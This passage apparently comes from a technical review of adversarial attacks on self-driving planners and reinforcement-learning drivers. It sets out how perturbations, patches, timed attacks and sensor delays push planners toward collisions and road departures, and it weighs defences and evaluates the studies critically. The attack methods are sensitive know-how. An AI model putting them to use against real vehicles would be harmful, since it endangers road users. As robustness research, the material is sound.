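The other three planners are versions of GTRS, which Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*. GTRS scores a large stored set of trajectories, called a vocabulary. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, GTRS-DP scored 4,096 trajectories only on their resemblance to human driving. GTRS-Aug scored 8,192 and GTRS-Dense 16,384, and both combined the resemblance score with predictions of collisions, road departures, progress and other outcomes. These predictions come from the same camera features as the resemblance score, so a perturbation can distort them too. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) builds an even denser vocabulary by combining stored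 paths with stored speed profiles, and it still selects a trajectory by score.

The candidates are only partly fixed, although Bouzidi and colleagues describe them as fixed. DiffusionDrive's two denoising steps depend on the images, and Li, Yao and colleagues' design adds 100 newly generated trajectories to the vocabulary for each scene. An attacker can therefore alter a candidate as well as change the ranking. The study measured how dangerous the final plans were, not how often a different candidate ranked first, so it doesn't separate these two effects.

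DiffusionDrive uses random noise to generate trajectories, but this randomness played no part in the attack's success. Bouzidi and colleagues fixed the planner's random seed, the number a computer uses to generate random values, so the same images always produced the same trajectory. The attack relied on small margins between scores. If the planner drew new noise each time, an attacker could average over many draws, as in expectation over transformations, but the study did not test this. The noise may also have little effect. When Liao and colleagues started an ordinary diffusion planner from 20 different random draws, it produced nearly the same trajectory each time, and DiffusionDrive's variety comes mostly from its anchors.

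Some planners use randomness to choose the final trajectory. Liao and colleagues describe VADv2, an earlier vocabulary planner, as sampling from 4,096 trajectories according to their scores, so an attack could make an unsafe plan more likely but not guarantee it.

### Finding a gradient through an all-or-nothing choice

Selecting the highest-scoring trajectory creates a problem for an attacker who uses gradients. A tiny change to the image alters the scores slightly, but usually the same candidate still ranks first. The selected trajectory then stays exactly the same, so its gradient with respect to the image is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image.

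Bouzidi and colleagues avoid this with a softmax relaxation, which replaces the winning trajectory with a weighted average of all the candidates. If candidate *v* has trajectory τ⁽ᵛ⁾ and score ℓᵥ, the average is

$$\hat\tau_\beta = \sum_v \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}\;\tau^{(v)}$$

The constant β controls how strongly the average is weighted towards the highest score. Suppose one candidate goes straight and scores 2.0, while another ends 3 metres to the left and scores 1.5. With β = 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the average ends 1.13 metres to the left. If the attacker narrows the gap between the scores from 0.5 to 0.3, the average moves to 1.28 metres. The car still plans to go straight, but the attacker can use the change in the average to measure progress. Once the gap falls below zero, the real plan jumps 3 metres to the left. Raising β to 10 brings the initial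 average closer to the real choice, only 0.02 metres to the left, but also makes the gradient smaller.

The attacker uses the average only to design the perturbation, and the tests used the planners' actual choices. The average can change without changing the top-ranked trajectory, for example if weight shifts between two lower-ranked ones. For the GTRS planners, the researchers calculated the average from the human-resemblance scores alone, although GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense choose by combining several scores. An attack that took every score into account might do more damage.

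### Aggression, boundary and braking

The attack also needs a measure of danger to maximise. Bouzidi and colleagues use the sum of three weighted terms calculated from the planned positions. Here *x*ₜ is the forward distance at step *t*, *y*ₜ is the sideways distance, Δₜ is the distance between consecutive planned positions, and *T* is the number of positions.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aggression}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} x_t - \gamma\sum_{t}|y_t|$$

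$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}|y_t| + \mu\max_t|y_t|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{braking}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t}\Delta_t + \lambda\sum_{t}(\Delta_t-\Delta_{t-1})^2$$

The aggression term rewards driving far forwards and penalises moving sideways, which a car might need to do to avoid an obstacle. The boundary term rewards moving sideways, especially the largest sideways distance, which pushes the plan towards the edge of the road. The braking term rewards a short plan with abrupt changes of speed. The constants γ, μ and λ set the balance within each term.

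None of the terms includes the positions of other vehicles. A plan to drive fast and straight causes a collision only when something is in the way, but that is common in traffic, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct trajectory or where nearby cars are. The terms partly conflict, because the aggression and braking terms change the planned distance in opposite directions.

### Results on four planners

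The researchers tested the attack in NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the planner receives the sensor data once and returns a plan for four seconds. A simulated car follows this plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark combines the results into the PDM score, named after a planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

$$\text{PDM score} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

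NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either failure makes the whole score 0. The other terms measure progress (EP), safe time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A safe plan that makes full progress but is uncomfortable scores 10/12, or 0.83. On the benchmark's difficult scenes, human drivers score 0.95 and a car that keeps its speed and direction scores 0.22. Bouzidi and colleagues used a version that also scores driving in the correct direction.

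In the main test, the attack used 20 steps of projected gradient descent to change only the front camera's image, by at most 8/255 per pixel. The table compares it with whichever of three other attacks did the most damage in each case.

| Planner | PDM score without attack | PDM score under DERAIL | Collisions without attack | Collisions under DERAIL | Highest collision rate under other attacks |
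|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.0% | 38.4% | 21.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 | 0.16 | 11.3% | 50.7% | 29.8% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 | 0.22 | 9.5% | 45.0% | 30.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 25.8% | 8.0% |

The attack also made GTRS-DP leave the road in 60.4% of scenes, compared with 3.5% before. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives this figure as the highest collision rate.)

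The GTRS planners collided surprisingly often in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, even without an attack. Li, Yao and colleagues reported collision rates of only about 1% to 2% for GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense on a split of real scenes chosen for its difficulty. The scenes and settings differ, but Bouzidi and colleagues may have tested weaker versions of these planners. The result for DiffusionDrive is clearer because that planner rarely collided without the attack.

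The other three attacks had the same pixel limit but different goals. One maximised the planner's ordinary training loss, which requires knowing the correct answers. Another made the encoder's features as different as possible from the originals. The third, DP-Attacker, disrupts the removal of noise. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen and Xue, 2024) introduced it to attack diffusion networks that control robots.

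An attack that changed the features without a driving goal had almost no effect on DiffusionDrive, whose PDM score was 0.92 under that attack and 0.91 without it. Bouzidi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each attack's gradient and the gradient of a separate collision measure. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. DERAIL's similarity averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two driving logs, while DP-Attacker's averaged about −0.02 and −0.07. The perturbation's direction therefore mattered as well as its size. The comparison favours DERAIL, though, because the researchers designed its terms around the failures that NAVSIM measures.

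### Which parts of the attack matter

The researchers also removed each term in turn. The table gives the collision rates.

| Attack | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 5.1% | 11.4% | 6.3% |
| All three terms | 63.3% | 66.5% | 60.8% | 48.7% |
| Without aggression | 40.5% | 53.2% | 44.3% | 17.7% |
| Without boundary | 46.8% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 43.0% |
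| Without braking | 63.9% | 70.9% | 55.7% | 57.0% |

These rates are higher than in the main test because the scenes were different. They are consistent with a sample of only 79 scenes, so each scene accounts for about 1.3 percentage points. The aggression term caused the most collisions, while the boundary term mainly caused road departures. Without the boundary term, DiffusionDrive's off-road rate fell from 40.5% to 3.8%. The braking term contributed little to collisions and seems to have reduced them on GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense, probably because it worked against the aggression term.

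Much smaller perturbations also increased collisions. On GTRS-Aug, a limit of 2/255 raised the collision rate from 11.4% to 30.4%. The rate reached 50.6% at 8/255 and 54.4% at 16/255, and did not change at 32/255. The front camera was the most effective target, but altering only the left camera worked nearly as well on DiffusionDrive, causing collisions in 41.2% of scenes compared with 44.3% for the front camera.

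An attacker can use a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every frame, instead of designing a new one for each image. With a universal perturbation, DiffusionDrive collided in 34.7% of scenes. On GTRS-DP, the universal pattern lowered the PDM score by 75.6%, slightly more than separate patterns for each frame (73.8%). If both attacks had the same pixel limit, the search for separate patterns did not always find the worst case, because it could have used the universal pattern in every frame. The main results may therefore underestimate what a stronger attack could do.

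### What a small margin proves

Bouzidi and colleagues explain their results by the decision margin between the chosen trajectory and a dangerous one. They use a Lipschitz constant, *L*, which caps how fast a score can change. If an attack changes the features by an amount *d*, no score can change by more than *Ld*. In the worst case, the safe trajectory's score falls by *Ld* and the dangerous one's rises by *Ld*, so a margin of *m* shrinks by 2*Ld*:

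$$\text{new margin} \;\ge\; m - 2Ld$$

The dangerous trajectory therefore can't rank first if *d* is less than *m*/(2*L*). The paper's Theorem 2 wrongly states that a change greater than *m*/(2*L*) is sufficient to cause a switch. The proof considers only the worst case, so it shows that *d* must reach this threshold before a switch is possible. It doesn't show that reaching the threshold guarantees a switch.

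Suppose the margin is 0.20 and *L* is 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.20. A feature change of 0.10 can alter each score by at most 0.05, so the margin stays at 0.10 or more and the planner's choice can't change. A feature change of 0.30 can alter each score by at most 0.15, so the new margin could be from −0.10 to 0.50. If the change raises both scores by 0.15, the margin is still 0.20 and the car follows the same plan.

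*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) states the relationship correctly and uses it to prove that image classifiers resist small perturbations. Its threshold is *m*/(√2*L*) because it caps the combined change in all the scores, which limits how far two scores can move towards each other. A network can be much more robust than this guarantee suggests. For one ordinary network, the smallest perturbation found to change the answer was about 80 times the largest the bound could rule out.

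The same correction applies when the perturbation is measured in pixels. The encoder has its own cap on how much the features can change for a given change in the pixels. If this cap is 100 in the example above, the bound rules out a switch only for pixel changes below 0.002. That is less than one brightness level, so the guarantee is useless in practice. It also doesn't establish whether an attack at 8/255 (about 0.031) will succeed.

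The paper makes a similar mistake about diffusion. Its Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on how far the final trajectory can move, and this bound may grow rapidly with the number of denoising steps. The paper concludes that these steps amplify the perturbation, but the bound shows only the largest possible effect, and the actual effect could still shrink at each step.

The experiments are better evidence of vulnerability than the theorems, because finding a perturbation that makes a planner choose a dangerous trajectory proves that one exists. But they don't support the paper's suggestion that a dense vocabulary is especially easy to attack. GTRS-Dense had the most candidates and was the hardest to attack, while GTRS-DP had the fewest of the three GTRS versions and was the easiest. In a dense vocabulary, the candidates with the closest scores may follow nearly the same path, in which case switching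 between them would do no harm. The important margin is the difference in score between the top candidate and the nearest dangerous one, which Bouzidi and colleagues did not report.

The paper attributes GTRS-Dense's resistance to its several safety scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because GTRS-Aug uses the same kinds of score and still collided in 45.0% of scenes under attack.

### Patches and a misleading success rate

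The researchers also tested adversarial patches by adding them to recorded images, not by printing them and photographing them from a car. They centred each patch on the nearest suitable vehicle between 5 and 10 metres away and made it half as wide and half as high as the vehicle. They trained one patch for each driving log (a continuous recording), using random rotations, shifts and changes of size. They tested each patch on the same log used to train it, so the results don't show how well it would work on a new road.

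The study counts any drop in the PDM score as a successful attack. The reported success rates match whole numbers of driving logs, so a success appears to mean that the average score for a log fell. The table compares trained patches with patches of random colours.

| Planner | Collisions without patch | Collisions with random patch | Collisions with trained patch | "Success" of random patch | "Success" of trained patch |
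|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 45% | 69% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55% | 61% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 48% | 51% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 42% | 52% |

Random patches "succeed" about half the time because a meaningless change is about as likely to lower the score slightly as to raise it. In a separate test on a single log, where the success rate can only be 0% or 100%, the random patch had a rate of 100% on both GTRS-Aug and DiffusionDrive. The PDM score fell by only 0.01% on GTRS-Aug and by 9.5% on DiffusionDrive.

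The success rate can also hide a real effect. On GTRS-Aug, the success rates of trained and random patches differ by only two logs out of 67, but the trained patches more than tripled the collision rate. DERAIL's main result is a 100% success rate for digital attacks on all four planners, which means only that the average score fell in every log. The collision rates are more informative, and a stricter success rate would count only switches from a safe plan to an unsafe one.

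Even by collision rate, the patches were much weaker than the digital attack. A patch covers a small part of the image and has to work in every scene of the log, whereas the main digital attack adapts to each frame.

### Simple defences and transfer to other planners

In the paper's supplement, the researchers tried to remove the digital perturbations by changing the colours, smoothing the images or adding random noise. Smoothing worked best for DiffusionDrive, reducing its collision rate under attack from 44.3% to 27.2%. It made almost no difference to GTRS-DP, which collided in 54.1% of scenes without smoothing and 54.7% with it. Random noise raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 37.3% to 41.2%.

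The tests assumed an attacker who had not prepared for these defences. An attacker who expected smoothing could include it in the search and would probably recover some of the lost effect on DiffusionDrive. The tests also didn't measure how much the defences would harm ordinary driving.

Most of the perturbations didn't transfer well to other planners, and they had almost no effect between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the networks and in image size, since a planner that shrinks the camera image more removes more of the fine pattern. Within the GTRS family, a perturbation designed on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78 and raised its collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%, about three more scenes out of 79. The supplement lists this as a 100% success rate too.

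An attacker would therefore need access to the target planner or a closely related one. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest designing perturbations on several planners at once to improve transfer, but did not test this.

### From a benchmark to a moving car

DERAIL shows that an attacker with full access to a planner's parameters and camera feed can make the planner return dangerous plans for recorded scenes. The attack takes one to two seconds to compute a perturbation for one image, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 to 40 metres in that time. A universal perturbation avoids this delay, but the attacker still has to insert it into the camera feed.

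The paper cites Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos as examples of companies already using this technology, but neither shows that a commercial car uses a planner like the four in the study. MotionDiffuser predicts the movements of road users, and the cited Cosmos work generates synthetic training data.

The supplement also describes NAVSIM as closed-loop, but the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the original version as open-loop testing with simulated scores. On the road, a planner that runs ten times per second would make 40 plans in the same four seconds, so a single bad one might do little harm, but repeated bad plans could take the car into situations it never encountered in training. *NAVSIM* found that its scores agree with closed-loop results better than distance errors do, but that comparison covered ordinary driving, not attacks.

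*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) tests its attack in closed-loop simulation. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into realistic images, here in a single step. The attacker uses this network to alter the camera image; the planners do not use flow matching. The attack converts the original image into noise, slightly changes both the noise and the step that turns it back into an image, and repeats this 50 times. It aims to change the planner's internal features as much as possible, especially those for the road and other areas that strongly influence the planner. It needs gradients from the part of the planner that produces these features, but no access to the rest.

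One target was SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. In open-loop tests on daytime scenes, the attack caused a collision, a road departure or a large lane deviation in 87.1% of cases. Ordinary projected gradient descent did so in 95.5%, but its changes were much easier to see.

Images designed to attack TransFuser, a planner that predicts a single trajectory, also succeeded against SimLingo in 46.7% of cases, but images designed to attack SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser in only 12.8%. That 12.8% success rate is too low to support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker needs to know only that the target uses a transformer, a common type of network.

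For the closed-loop test, they altered one frame in ten while SimLingo drove ten routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark, which has 220 (*Comfortably Stuck*, 2026). Average route completion fell from 100% to 17.3%, with an off-road rate of 40.1% and an average of 1.5 collisions. A rival attack that changed the image's colours reduced route completion to zero because the car stopped on every route, and it caused no collisions. Route completion alone therefore doesn't show how dangerous an attack is. Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to make, which is too slow for real traffic, although a simulator can be paused for that long.

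Maximising the change in features worked well here but hardly affected DiffusionDrive in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests. The reason is uncertain because the planners and attacks differ in many ways. It may be that a planner that predicts a single trajectory, such as TransFuser, moves it whenever the features change, while a planner that ranks candidates keeps its choice until another candidate scores as high.

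Attackers can also disrupt end-to-end driving without access to the network. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulated electromagnetic interference, false objects added to the image, and camera blur caused by sound. These attacks reduced the closed-loop driving scores of TransFuser and a similar system, InterFuser, by up to 99%, even though the lidar and other sensors still worked normally. The test used a single 1,130-metre simulated route, and the attacks aimed to disrupt the driving, not to make the planner choose a particular trajectory.

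## Choosing the moment to disturb a reinforcement-learning driver

The planners in the last section learned mainly from recordings of human driving. Driving software can also learn by trial and error in a simulator, which is called reinforcement learning. An attacker who disturbs such a driver has to choose when to act as well as what to change, because a brief error is harmless at most moments of a drive.

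### A policy learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that turns an observation into an action. After each action the simulator returns a reward, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the number of steps in the drive, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

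In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained policies to turn left across traffic at a junction without lights in the traffic simulator SUMO. The observation is 26 numbers: the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction, speed and heading of six nearby vehicles. The action is an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². The reward at each step is the car's speed divided by 15 m/s, minus 1 if it crashes. A car driving at 13 m/s collects a total reward of about 26 over a full episode of 30 steps. If it crashes halfway, it misses the remaining 13 and receives the penalty of 1.

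Many policies output a distribution over actions, such as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. During training, the software draws each action at random from this distribution so that the policy tries different accelerations. In tests, Fan and colleagues' software takes the most likely action, which for a bell curve is the mean, so the same observation always leads to the same action.

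If an attack moves the mean from braking to accelerating, a car that uses the mean accelerates every time, while a car that samples its actions is just more likely to accelerate, as in the softmax example earlier. Sampling can also make a policy harder to exploit. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives a small example in which a policy that chooses at random does at least as well against the best attacker as any of the eight deterministic policies. It also proves that an optimal policy against such an attacker doesn't always exist. But random accelerations on a road are risky even when nobody is attacking.

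### A limit on size and a budget of attacks

The attacker changes what the policy receives and leaves the traffic alone, unlike the driver in the earlier section who misled a forecast by altering his own path. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses this model, in which the true state of the world stays the same and the policy acts on a false one. Fan and colleagues add a budget:

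$$\max_{x,\,\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\bar r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad s'_t=s_t+x_t\delta_t,\quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \sum_t x_t\le\Gamma$$

The observation is *s*ₜ and the disturbance is δₜ, which can change each number in the observation by at most ε. The switch *x*ₜ is 1 when the attacker acts and 0 otherwise, and Γ is the number of attacks allowed per episode. The attacker's reward *r̄*ₜ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

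There are nearly 32,000 ways to place up to four attacks in 30 steps, even before the attacker chooses a disturbance. Fan and colleagues therefore train a second policy to attack the first. At each step:

1. The attacking policy receives the true observation, the action the driver would take, and the number of attacks left.
2. It outputs a switch and a "lure" action, the acceleration it is trying to cause.
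3. If the switch is on and attacks remain, a gradient search looks for a disturbance that moves the driver's action towards the lure.
4. The driver acts on the altered observation, and the simulator moves all the vehicles from their true positions.

Fan and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacking policy has no access to the driver's parameters. But the gradient search in step 3 requires those parameters or a good substitute.

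The physical error that ε allows depends on how the software scales its observations. If it scaled 200 metres to 1, an ε of 0.05 would let the attacker shift another car's observed position by up to 10 metres.

### Which moments matter

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a policy's own probabilities to choose the moment. Their attack on Atari games measures how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst:

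$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)$$

The attacker acts only when *c* reaches a threshold. In the table-tennis game Pong, the preference is weak while the ball is far away and strong just before the ball reaches the paddle, when a wrong move loses the point. Across five games, this method reduced the score as much as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks.

Lin and colleagues attack when the decision margin is large, because a large margin marks a moment when the choice matters. Most attackers in earlier sections benefited from a small margin, which is easier to reverse. Waiting for a large margin is less suited to driving, because a policy may strongly prefer accelerating on an empty road, where braking reduces the reward but causes no crash. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding their attacker only for collisions.

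They tested it on policies trained with three common algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, and with FNI-RL, a method designed for safety. The table shows the share of 100 episodes that ended in a crash when the attacker used projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Driver | No attack | Random lures at every step | Learned lures at every step | Learned lures at chosen moments | Attacks per episode, every step | Attacks per episode, chosen moments |
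|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 39% | 95% | 96% | 18.4 | 2.7 |
| SAC | 0% | 39% | 79% | 98% | 22.8 | 3.4 |
| TD3 | 20% | 73% | 99% | 90% | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 38% | 97% | 89% | 17.1 | 3.0 |

Two or three well-timed attacks caused about as many crashes as 17 to 23 constant ones. A left turn is dangerous only for the few seconds when the car crosses oncoming traffic, and disturbances at other times can work against the attacker. Random lures slowed the SAC driver from an average of 13.2 to 11.0 m/s, whereas the timed attack left it at 13.6 m/s, fast enough to reach and hit the crossing traffic.

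The timed attack clearly beat the constant one only on SAC. An ideal attacker with no limit on its attacks could never do worse than one with a limit, because it could effectively skip an attack by choosing a lure that matches what the driver was going to do anyway. The 19-percentage-point gap therefore probably reflects how well each attacker learned. When Fan and colleagues replaced PGD with a single-step search, the constant attack did better on SAC, 94% to 88%.

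### Learning from earlier attacks

A tight budget makes an attacker harder to train, because it rarely causes a crash by chance and so gets little reward to learn from. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, start from attacks that have already worked. They collect successful episodes from older attackers and train an "expert" to imitate them. The expert combines five networks, each made up of three specialised sub-networks. The new attacker then maximises

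$$L_{\text{PPO}}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{expert}}\right)$$

The first term is the usual PPO training objective. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's distribution over actions is from the expert's and is zero when they match. The weight β depends on how far the attacker's recent rewards fall short of the best possible. If β is proportional to this shortfall, it drops by two thirds as the collision rate rises from 40% to 80%. A fixed weight would keep making the attacker imitate the expert even after surpassing it.

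The main test allowed four attacks in at most 30 steps, with ε = 0.05. It used the left turn and a second SUMO scene in which the car merges from a slip road. Without an attack, the drivers crashed in at most 2% of episodes. The table gives the collision rates under attack, averaged over five training runs.

| Driver | Left turn, no expert | Left turn, with expert | Merge, no expert | Merge, with expert |
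|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7% | 63.7% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SAC | 72.3% | 81.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3 | 39.2% | 80.5% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

The expert's guidance raises the average from 64.0% to 72.4%, but most of the gain comes from the left turn against TD3. The unguided attacker's results varied widely between training runs in that case, and the expert made them consistent. Two simpler ways of using the same expert reached 79.8% and 78.2% there, so the adjustable weight added little. In the merge, the expert alone caused crashes in only 16% of episodes against PPO, which may explain why its guidance barely helped there.

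### Choosing the sensor as well as the moment

The split temporal adversary in *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) disturbs the timing of the data instead of its content. It attacks policies that combine a front-camera image with numbers for the car's speed and planned route. Such systems usually pair readings from different sensors if their timestamps are close enough, without checking that the contents belong to the same instant. The attack replaces either the image or the numbers with the genuine reading from ten steps earlier, so the combined input describes a scene that never existed. If a step lasted 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s would receive its current speed with an image from 10 metres further back.

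At each step, STA decides whether to attack and, if so, which of the two inputs to delay. Training updates the choice of input only on steps with an attack, because the choice has no effect on other steps. STA earns a reward only for collisions, as in Fan and colleagues' attacks.

The tests ran in one town of the driving simulator CARLA, with dense traffic and clear weather. Three of the four drivers were a PPO policy, a SAC policy and the researchers' own version of DARRL, a method designed to withstand altered observations. The fourth used a vision-language model. The table shows collision rates.

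| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
| Random delay to one input | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Random delay to both inputs | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 2% |
| PGD with learned timing | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% | 2% |
| STA | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 62% |

The random-delay attacks used more delays but caused far fewer crashes, which shows that choosing the moment and the input matters. Against SAC, STA led PGD by only three or four episodes in 250. The result for the vision-language driver is striking, but PGD had no effect on that driver, so PGD is a weak baseline there.

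STA attacks too often to be called sparse. It can attack up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps, and it averaged 24 to 27 attacks. Xiong and Chang report that it made 17.8% fewer attacks than PGD on the PPO driver, but a crash ends the episode, so an attack that causes more crashes has fewer steps to act in.

STA is easier to carry out than the SUMO attacks because delaying a reading requires no gradient. But the attacker still needs to know what the driver would do with the true observation before the driver receives the altered one. In practice, the attacker would need to run a copy of the policy alongside the car's own.

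### Training the driver and the attacker together

The most direct defence is to expose the driver to attacks while it learns, much as engineers do with perception networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* alternates between training an attacker against a fixed driver and training the driver against that attacker. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, so the driver learns nothing, while weak ones add little robustness.

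Many earlier defences treat training as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the driver loses. In the left-turn example, the driver loses all 26 points if the attacker stops the car at the start of the episode, but only 14 if the car crashes halfway. A zero-sum attacker may therefore learn to hold the car still, which gives the driver little practice at avoiding crashes. In a general-sum game, the two sides have separate rewards, so the attacker can aim only for collisions while the driver still has to balance speed and safety.

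Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a general-sum attacker that can act at every step. Their method, IGCARL, also places two constraints on the driver:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\text{adv}}(o,\pi(o))\right]\le\epsilon_1,\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\pi(o)-\pi(o')\rVert^2\right]\le\epsilon_2$$

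*Q*^adv is the attacker's estimate of how likely an action is to lead to a crash. The constraint on *Q*^adv keeps the driver's actions safe when the observation *o* is accurate. The other constraint keeps the driver's action similar when the attacker replaces *o* with *o*′. Training adds a penalty for breaking each constraint and raises that penalty for as long as the driver keeps breaking the constraint.

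Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, train against an attacker with a budget of five attacks in 30 steps. Their method, CARRL, is "criticality-aware" because it concentrates on the few moments when an attack could cause a crash. At most a sixth of the steps in a full episode are under attack, so a driver that learned from random samples of its experience would rarely practise on them. CARRL stores the attacked steps separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also limits how much an attack can change the driver's distribution over actions:

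$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s'_t)\big)\;\middle|\;x_t=1\right]\le 0.1$$

The condition *x*ₜ = 1 restricts this constraint to attacked steps. At all other steps the two observations are identical, so including them would make the average look small even if the driver reacted badly to attacks.

Both teams tested their methods on the SUMO left turn. The table shows collision rates, and average speeds without an attack. SAC-Lag is a version of SAC with an added safety constraint.

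| Attacker | Driver | Speed, no attack | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, ε = 0.03 | Collisions, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL's, every step | PPO | 13.05 m/s | 0% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| | DARRL | 12.78 m/s | 1.5% | 42.8% | 31.8% |
| | IGCARL | 12.57 m/s | 0% | 25.5% | 12.8% |
| CARRL's, up to five attacks | PPO | 12.97 m/s | 0% | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| | DARRL | 12.73 m/s | 18.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% |
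| | SAC-Lag | 12.68 m/s | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% |
| | CARRL | 10.98 m/s | 0% | 3.7% | 4.4% |

Both defences greatly reduced collisions under attack. IGCARL's headline improvement of 27.9% is relative. At ε = 0.05, 87.2% of its turns were successful, compared with 68.2% for DARRL, a difference of 19 percentage points. CARRL's headline figure of 22.66% is a difference in percentage points from the hardest test, at ε = 0.07. CARRL's collision rate jumped to 38.7% in that test, so its protection weakens quickly once disturbances exceed a certain size.

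IGCARL's collision rate fell when the limit on the size of the attacker's disturbance rose from 0.03 to 0.05. An attacker with the larger limit can still use any disturbance the smaller limit allows, so if the same driver faced both attackers, the one with the larger limit had not found its best attack. In that case, the 12.8% would underestimate the danger.

IGCARL drives about 4% slower than PPO in ordinary traffic, and CARRL about 15% slower. At the maximum deceleration of 7.6 m/s², a car needs 11.1 metres to stop from the speed of CARRL's PPO baseline, but 7.9 metres from CARRL's own speed. Some of CARRL's robustness may therefore come from driving slowly. Wei and colleagues did not include a PPO driver limited to 11 m/s, which would have been a useful comparison.

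The baselines' crash rates also differ between studies. Without an attack, DARRL crashed in 1.5% of episodes in one study and 18.3% in the other, although the scene was nearly the same and the two teams share several members. SAC's rates were 0% and 10.8%. Part of each method's lead may depend on how well the researchers trained the methods they compared it with.

### Attackers the driver did not train against

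Wei and colleagues removed their attacker's budget and compared CARRL with a version trained against constant attacks. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If these are percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper, the car neither crashed nor completed the turn in about 33 points more of the episodes. CARRL seems to have avoided many of those crashes by not completing the turn. The attacker was also similar to the one CARRL had trained against.

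Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL with random noise and with disturbances along the policy's gradient, measuring how much the driver's action changed rather than whether it crashed. The changes were small, but TD3 also looked stable in the gradient test, yet still crashed in 76.5% of episodes under the learned attack at ε = 0.05. A driver can react only slightly to each disturbance and still drift into a collision over several steps.

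Neither study tested delayed sensor data, so it remains unknown whether a driver trained against altered data would also withstand delayed data. STA's results for DARRL don't answer this, because Xiong and Chang trained all their drivers on unaltered observations, without the exposure to attacks that DARRL relies on.

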